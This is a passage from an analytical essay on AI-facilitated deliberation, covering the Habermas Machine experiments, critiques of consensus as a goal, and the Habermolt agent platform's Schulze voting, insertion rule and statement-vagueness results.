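Participants' views also converged. The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a proposal and the share who disagreed. Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement didn't change.

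Majorities grew in 29–32% of rounds and minorities in 20–26%. A statement could therefore look more representative at the end partly because members' opinions had moved towards it. The analysis of minority weight avoids this problem by using the opinions people wrote at the start.

In the citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, there was some evidence that different groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. This may be because the same generator nudged all the groups the same way. The researchers found no significant link between a lean in the statements and changes in opinion, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so a modest effect is possible.

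### Later experiments and willingness to take part

No independent team seems to have published a replication of the comparison with human mediators. The closest later evidence, on a different task, comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which reports two experiments with 879 people. Groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities, and facilitation by a language model brought no significant improvement at the group level. The facilitators took part in live discussions, whereas the Habermas Machine collects private opinions and holds votes between drafts.

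The original experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now old. In the developers' tests, their fine-tuned version of Chinchilla outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had only prompted. Current models might reverse that result, so the 56% figure is best read as describing one older system.

It is also unclear who would take part outside an experiment. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. The survey didn't show them any AI-written statements. If sceptics also hold different views on the issue, their absence would shift the median, just as people dropping out would.

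### Is consensus the right goal?

Some critics object to the system's aim rather than its performance. Zaghouani (2026) summarises several of them in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the machine is named, didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of training data, target and voting method already reflects a view of what deliberation is for. He and Oleart also warn that such technology can take the politics out of political disputes.

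In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI should summarise opinions, encourage reflection and moderate discussions without drawing conclusions on people's behalf. They do not oppose the Habermas Machine and cite it as an example of AI that identifies agreement. However, a generator that writes the group's position does more than identify existing agreement.

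Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say that a group statement can reflect a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because it came from a fair process, even if they don't fully share its position. In 2026, members of the team added that common ground can mean propositions that people accept for the sake of a discussion. On this view, a useful statement could report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people could still reject it.

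This is a reasonable defence of the goal, but it makes the experimental results harder to interpret. If people endorse statements because the process was fair, high endorsement doesn't show that a statement is near their own positions. The developers also trained the system to maximise endorsement, so training rewarded reporting a disagreement only when doing so made the statement more popular.

Zaghouani proposes requiring every draft to include a line naming the unresolved conflicts, and letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents their views. For the driving charge, the line might be "We disagree about whether residents should pay." This would commit the group to describing its disagreement honestly, though not to a policy, and would make it harder to present vague wording as agreement.

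### Larger groups

In the 2026 discussion, members of the original team acknowledge that using the same procedure in much larger groups and optimising for endorsement might lead to short, bland statements, even though the statements for small groups were informative. As a possible solution, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and finally combining the ten clusters.

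This arrangement could weaken the pull towards the median. If a simple majority decided at every stage, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people in total, could determine the final statement. Random seating would make such an extreme result practically impossible, but seating people by neighbourhood could produce a milder version of it.

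## A public platform where agents write and rank the statements: Habermolt

In the Habermas Machine's experiments, a single generator wrote all the drafts. On Habermolt, any participating agent can add a draft at any time, every agent ranks the whole pool, and the Schulze method picks the winner. This is the closest real case of free entry under a Condorcet-consistent rule. The winning statements are fairly vague, but comparing them with statements written in other ways suggests that voting isn't the main cause.

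Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the platform during a research fellowship in 2026. When Low and colleagues described it that May, it had 159 agents and 140 deliberations, averaging about 17 opinions each.

### From an interview to a ranking

Each user has an agent, which interviews them in a chat and keeps notes on their views. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. In each one, it does two or three things:

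1. It writes the user's opinion in two to four sentences, based on its notes.
2. If it judges that an important position is missing, it may read everyone's opinions and add a candidate statement of one to three sentences.
3. It ranks all the candidate statements.

Habermolt recalculates the winner whenever somebody adds a statement or edits a contribution. It has no rounds and no automatic end, so the consensus statement is whichever one currently leads.

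Unlike the citizen-candidates described earlier, agents don't have to propose their own user's position. They can also see all the opinions, so they could estimate where the median is if they were trying to win. But the prompt for writing statements doesn't mention winning. It calls for a specific, actionable statement that finds common ground and takes a clear position most participants can support. The prompt for opinions forbids hedging and presenting both sides.

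The ranking prompt also includes the instruction "Rank vague statements LOW." In the earlier interval model, an agent that followed this instruction would penalize a wide range more heavily. Habermolt is a fairly demanding test of the vagueness claim because both the writers and the voters are instructed against vague wording.

### New statements enter in the middle

The platform needs a complete ranking from every agent, so it inserts each new statement at the median rank of the existing agents' rankings. Agents can move the statement the next time they are active. Low and colleagues call the median rank an unbiased starting position.

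The platform's placement of a new statement is neutral in that it ignores what the statement says, but it can decide which one leads in the meantime. Suppose the five residents' agents have ranked four drafts, at 0.15, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95, by distance. The draft at 0.40 is the Condorcet winner. An agent then adds a draft at 0.50, the median, and the platform places it third in every ranking.

| Opponent | Votes for the draft at 0.50 on entry | Votes after everyone re-ranks |
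|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.40 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.95 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The draft at 0.40 stays in the lead, although three residents prefer the new one. Only the median resident's agent can change this by re-ranking, because the other four agents already rank the new draft correctly against the one at 0.40.

When the pool contains an even number of drafts on one issue and agents rank by distance, the current winner always stays the winner when a new draft enters. Suppose fewer than half the drafts are to the winner's left. The median agent and everyone to the left of the median prefer the winner to every draft on its right, so the only drafts they can rank above it are those on its left. The winner is therefore in the upper half of a majority of the rankings, and it beats a new draft placed in the middle of each ranking. The same argument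 applies with left and right swapped if fewer than half the drafts are to the winner's right.

With an odd number of drafts, a newcomer placed just above the middle statement in every ranking can become the Condorcet winner whatever its content. Take the earlier pool of drafts at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.80, which two, one and two agents rank first. If the newcomer takes second place in every ranking, it beats 0.25 and 0.80 by 3–2 and 0.45 by 4–1, even if it proposes a charge of €50. Low and colleagues don't specify whether a newcomer goes above or below the middle statement. If it goes below, the draft at 0.45 still wins. The problem is less likely in larger pools, because on a single issue it arises only if a majority of agents rank the current winner exactly in the middle.

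How long these effects last depends on how often agents re-rank. Low and colleagues report exactly one ranking per agent in each deliberation, and they cite this as evidence that agents rarely revise their rankings. But the platform might overwrite old rankings, which would also leave one per agent however often they were revised. If agents do rarely re-rank, a new statement depends on agents that join later and rank the whole pool from scratch. For example, if a new statement starts 60–40 behind the leader among 100 agents, and 70% of later agents prefer it, more than 50 more agents would have to join before it took the lead.

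The insertion rule also suspends some of the Schulze method's protection against clones. A near-copy of the leading draft starts in the middle of each ranking instead of next to the original, so the two aren't clones on the ballots until the agents re-rank. This doesn't harm the leader in the even-sized case, but the method's theoretical properties then apply to rankings that the agents haven't fully made themselves.

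The result is mixed for the claim that drafts converge on the median voter. Any agent can still submit a central draft, and that draft wins once enough agents have ranked it. Until then, the rule tends to favour whichever statement is already ahead, so the current winner may be further from the median than the most central draft.

### Ten ways to produce a statement

To see whether the agents' incentive to win harms the result, Low and colleagues compared the platform's winners with statements from nine other methods, using the same 10 deliberations. The methods fall into four groups:

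- In three of them, a language model reads all the opinions and writes one statement, without a vote. These single-call methods differ only in their prompts.
- Two use the platform's own statements and rankings. One is the deployed Schulze vote, and the other applies a Bradley–Terry model to the same rankings.
- Two start from a fixed pool of 15 statements that a language model writes for the agents to rank.
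- Three use an "anchored" pool, in which each agent writes a statement based on its own user's opinion and doesn't look for the centre of the group.

Two other language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For representativeness, a judge read an agent's notes and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline statement from the single-call method with the standard prompt. The judge saw the two statements in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same one each time. The score is the share of counted verdicts that the method won, so the baseline scores 0.50 by definition.

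The judges rated actionability from 1 to 5. A statement of pure principle scores 1, and one that gives a direction without specifics scores 2. A concrete proposal that lacks something important, such as a timeline, scores 3. A statement needs a specific actor, a specific action and at least one binding detail to score 4, and it scores 5 if it reads like legislation.

| Method | Representativeness (GPT) | Representativeness (Claude) | Actionability (GPT) | Actionability (Claude) |
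|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single call, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single call, "strongest position" | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Platform, Schulze method | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Platform, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Fixed pool, varied policies | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Fixed pool, strong positions | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
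| Anchored pool, Bradley–Terry | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Anchored pool, most acceptable of top three | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Anchored pool, most disagreeable | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

### Vague with or without a vote

The voted statements are vague by this measure, with averages of 2.2 and 1.5. At those levels, a typical winning statement describes roughly what should happen but not who should do it or how. This is close to Low and colleagues' example for level 2, "AI systems should be transparent and accountable."

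But the baseline statements, written without a vote, were no more concrete. They scored 1.8 and 1.4, slightly below the voted winners under both judges. The baseline prompt also asked for a specific statement that somebody could disagree with and banned hedging, so the comparison isn't especially weak. If voting made wording much vaguer, the platform's winners should have scored clearly lower than the baseline.

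Changing the prompt made a much larger difference. The "be specific" prompt called for the most concrete position that the majority supports, including who should do what and by when. Its statements scored 2.1 points above the baseline under the GPT judge and 1.5 points above it under the Claude judge, while the platform's winners differed from the baseline by only 0.4 and 0.1 points. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the baseline and the "be specific" statements from the same opinions, each in a single call, so it was able to write concretely but usually didn't when the prompt merely called for something specific.

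Changing the pool had little effect on actionability. Fixed pools of varied policies scored 2.3 and 1.8, barely above the platform's score, and every method with an anchored pool scored below 2. This is surprising because Low and colleagues report that anchored pools were two to three times as diverse as pools written with the platform's own prompt. A diverse pool gives voters more positions to choose from, but all its drafts can still be vague. For example, "The city should put residents first" and "The city should put businesses first" take very different positions without specifying what drivers would pay.

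The "strongest position" prompt was an instruction to express a view that a substantial minority or slim majority held passionately, with a warning against settling on the centre of the group. The resulting statements had the lowest actionability scores under both judges. Moving away from the centre didn't make the wording more concrete, which is further evidence that a statement's position and its commitment are separate.

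Actionability also differs somewhat from commitment. "Drivers should never pay to enter the centre" rules out every charge, but would probably score 2 because it doesn't say who must act or how. "The transport department must publish a review of driving charges within 90 days" might score 4, although it leaves the city free to charge any amount. The low scores show that the winning statements lacked practical detail, but the statements may have ruled out more than the scores suggest.

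The comparison also can't isolate the effect of selection, because the systems differ in their prompts, number of authors and amount of time (the platform's statements came from weeks of activity). A cleaner test would score every statement in each pool and check whether the winners were vaguer than the losers. Swapping the Schulze method for Bradley–Terry changed actionability by only 0.1, but both methods used the same rankings and may often have picked the same statement.

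The sample is also small, at 10 deliberations, so a difference of 0.1 in the average amounts to about one level on one statement. The judges' ratings depended on their instructions, too. With an earlier prompt that didn't define each level, the Claude judge gave 95% of statements a 2. The researchers scored one winner per deliberation, so they didn't measure whether the wording became vaguer as new statements replaced old ones. The repetition claim therefore remains untested here, even though the platform runs continuously.

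### Does concrete wording cost support?

Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off. In their view, wording that suits every agent can draw only on views they all share, so it is usually generic. Naming an actor or a deadline will put some agents off.

The strength of this trade-off depends on the judge. Under the GPT judge, the "be specific" statements won only 26% of their comparisons with the baseline, while the platform's winners won 62%. Under the Claude judge, the figures were 87% and 93%, so an extra 1.4 points of actionability came with a win rate only six percentage points lower. The researchers' remark that agents don't recognise the specific statement as theirs fits only the GPT judge's results.

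They also describe the best methods as lying on a frontier, meaning that no other method beats them on both measures. Any frontier of this kind slopes downwards by definition, because a method that did worse on both measures would not be on it. Across all ten methods, the two scores in the table correlate at about zero under the GPT judge and 0.4 under the Claude judge. Most of the methods that agents disliked weren't concrete at all. The evidence for a trade-off therefore comes mainly from one prompt under one judge.

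The platform's high representativeness is more encouraging for the median claim. Its winners beat the baseline under both judges, as we would expect if they were closer to the median agent. One possible reason is that the baseline prompt asked for the majority's position, whereas the platform's prompt asked for common ground. In the example with five residents, a statement written for the three who want the highest charges might propose €7, and it would lose 3–2 to one at €5. But nobody measured how close the statements were to the median agent, and agents might have preferred the platform's winners for other reasons, such as because they mentioned more of the agents' concerns. The judges also never compared the voted winner with the "be specific" statement, so we don't know which one a majority would choose.

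Low and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having a language model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. For example, it might turn "The city should introduce a fair charge" into "The city should charge €8 from January". But the agents chose the original and might reject the new version. The platform could add the rewritten statement to the pool and have the agents rank it before it replaces the original.

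### Agents that write alike

The median voter theorem applies to the rankings that agents submit, which may not match what their users want. Low and colleagues looked for signs of a mismatch by measuring how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using the cosine similarity between the encoded texts. This similarity is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction.

| How the opinion was produced | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
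|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent, from its existing notes | 0.745 | 766 |
| Agent that the user runs elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those written after an interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. Outside agents presumably used a wider range of language models, but their opinions were just as similar.

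This could mean that the models filled gaps in their notes with their own default views. If so, the vote might converge on the wrong median. Suppose the agents' default is a charge of €7 (0.7) and each opinion they express is halfway between that and the user's own. The five residents' positions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The agents now appear to agree more, and they elect a draft at €6 instead of €5.

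The similarity scores can't confirm this. Texts can be alike because they share a style or vocabulary, and the prompt required every opinion to start with a clear claim. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and people willing to be interviewed may hold more varied views. The agents also consult their notes when they rank statements, so their votes could differ more than their opinions do.

Users could correct these errors, but few try. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a hosted agent, only 8 had revised one. The platform sends a weekly email that highlights an action the user might disagree with. About half of the 15 recorded critiques followed a one-off reminder of this kind.

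The critiques are too few to generalise from, but some concern vagueness. Several users wanted weaker claims. One changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another replaced "always" with "generally" and added a narrow exception. Others wanted their opinion to acknowledge an alternative that the agent had left out. Since the prompt forbids hedging, the agents may have stated opinions more definitely than the users they represented would have.

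### The founders on blandness

In the platform's launch text on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, Low and colleagues wrote that its voting rule, the Schulze method, "finds genuine common ground across all positions". By July 2026, the founders were more critical. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys (2026) compared the process to a popularity contest that produces "bland statements nobody objects to". They explained that agreement stops being a good measure once it becomes the target.

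Their description of the statements agrees with the low actionability scores, but the explanation is less certain because the baseline statements were just as vague without ever competing in a vote. Competition might still have made the platform's drafts blander, with some other feature of the process offsetting the effect, but the comparison provides no evidence of that.

Under the Schulze method, a bland statement has to beat its rivals head to head, so a lack of objections isn't enough to win. Whether it beats them depends on how support for the specific proposals is divided. Suppose a third of residents want a driving charge, a third want fewer parking spaces and a third want more bus lanes. If everyone's second choice is "The city should reduce traffic", that statement beats each specific proposal by two to one. But if 51% rank the driving charge first, the charge wins. If the agents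 follow their instructions and rank the vague statement last, it loses every contest in both cases.

Another possible cause is that the drafts in the pool were too similar. Low and colleagues refer to an earlier diagnosis of "statement-pool collapse", and the name suggests this problem, but the only related figure in their paper is that anchored pools were two to three times as diverse as those written with the platform's prompt. Similar drafts would be unsurprising when every agent reads the same opinions and receives the same request for common ground. Agents can't choose a concrete statement if the pool doesn't contain one. But the more diverse anchored pools still produced vague winners, so avoiding collapse wouldn't be enough to prevent them.

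Low and Duys call for game-theoretic analysis of the voting rule and of how easily people could exploit it, for example by sending several agents or pushing an agent towards a more extreme position. On a single issue with honest rankings by distance, sending several agents is the greater danger. If the resident at 0.9 sends two extra agents, the median of the seven votes is 0.7 and the winning charge can rise from €5 to €7. If the resident pretends to want the maximum charge of €10, the median stays at 0.5 and the charge stays at €5. Exaggeration could matter more with several issues, or with false rankings like those in the earlier example.

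Such an analysis would also have to include the insertion rule. An author who expects that other agents will rarely re-rank has a reason to submit a draft early, before most of them have joined. Besides outvoting others at the end, somebody who controls several agents could have them add a statement and immediately move it to the top of their own rankings, while it stayed in the middle of everyone else's.
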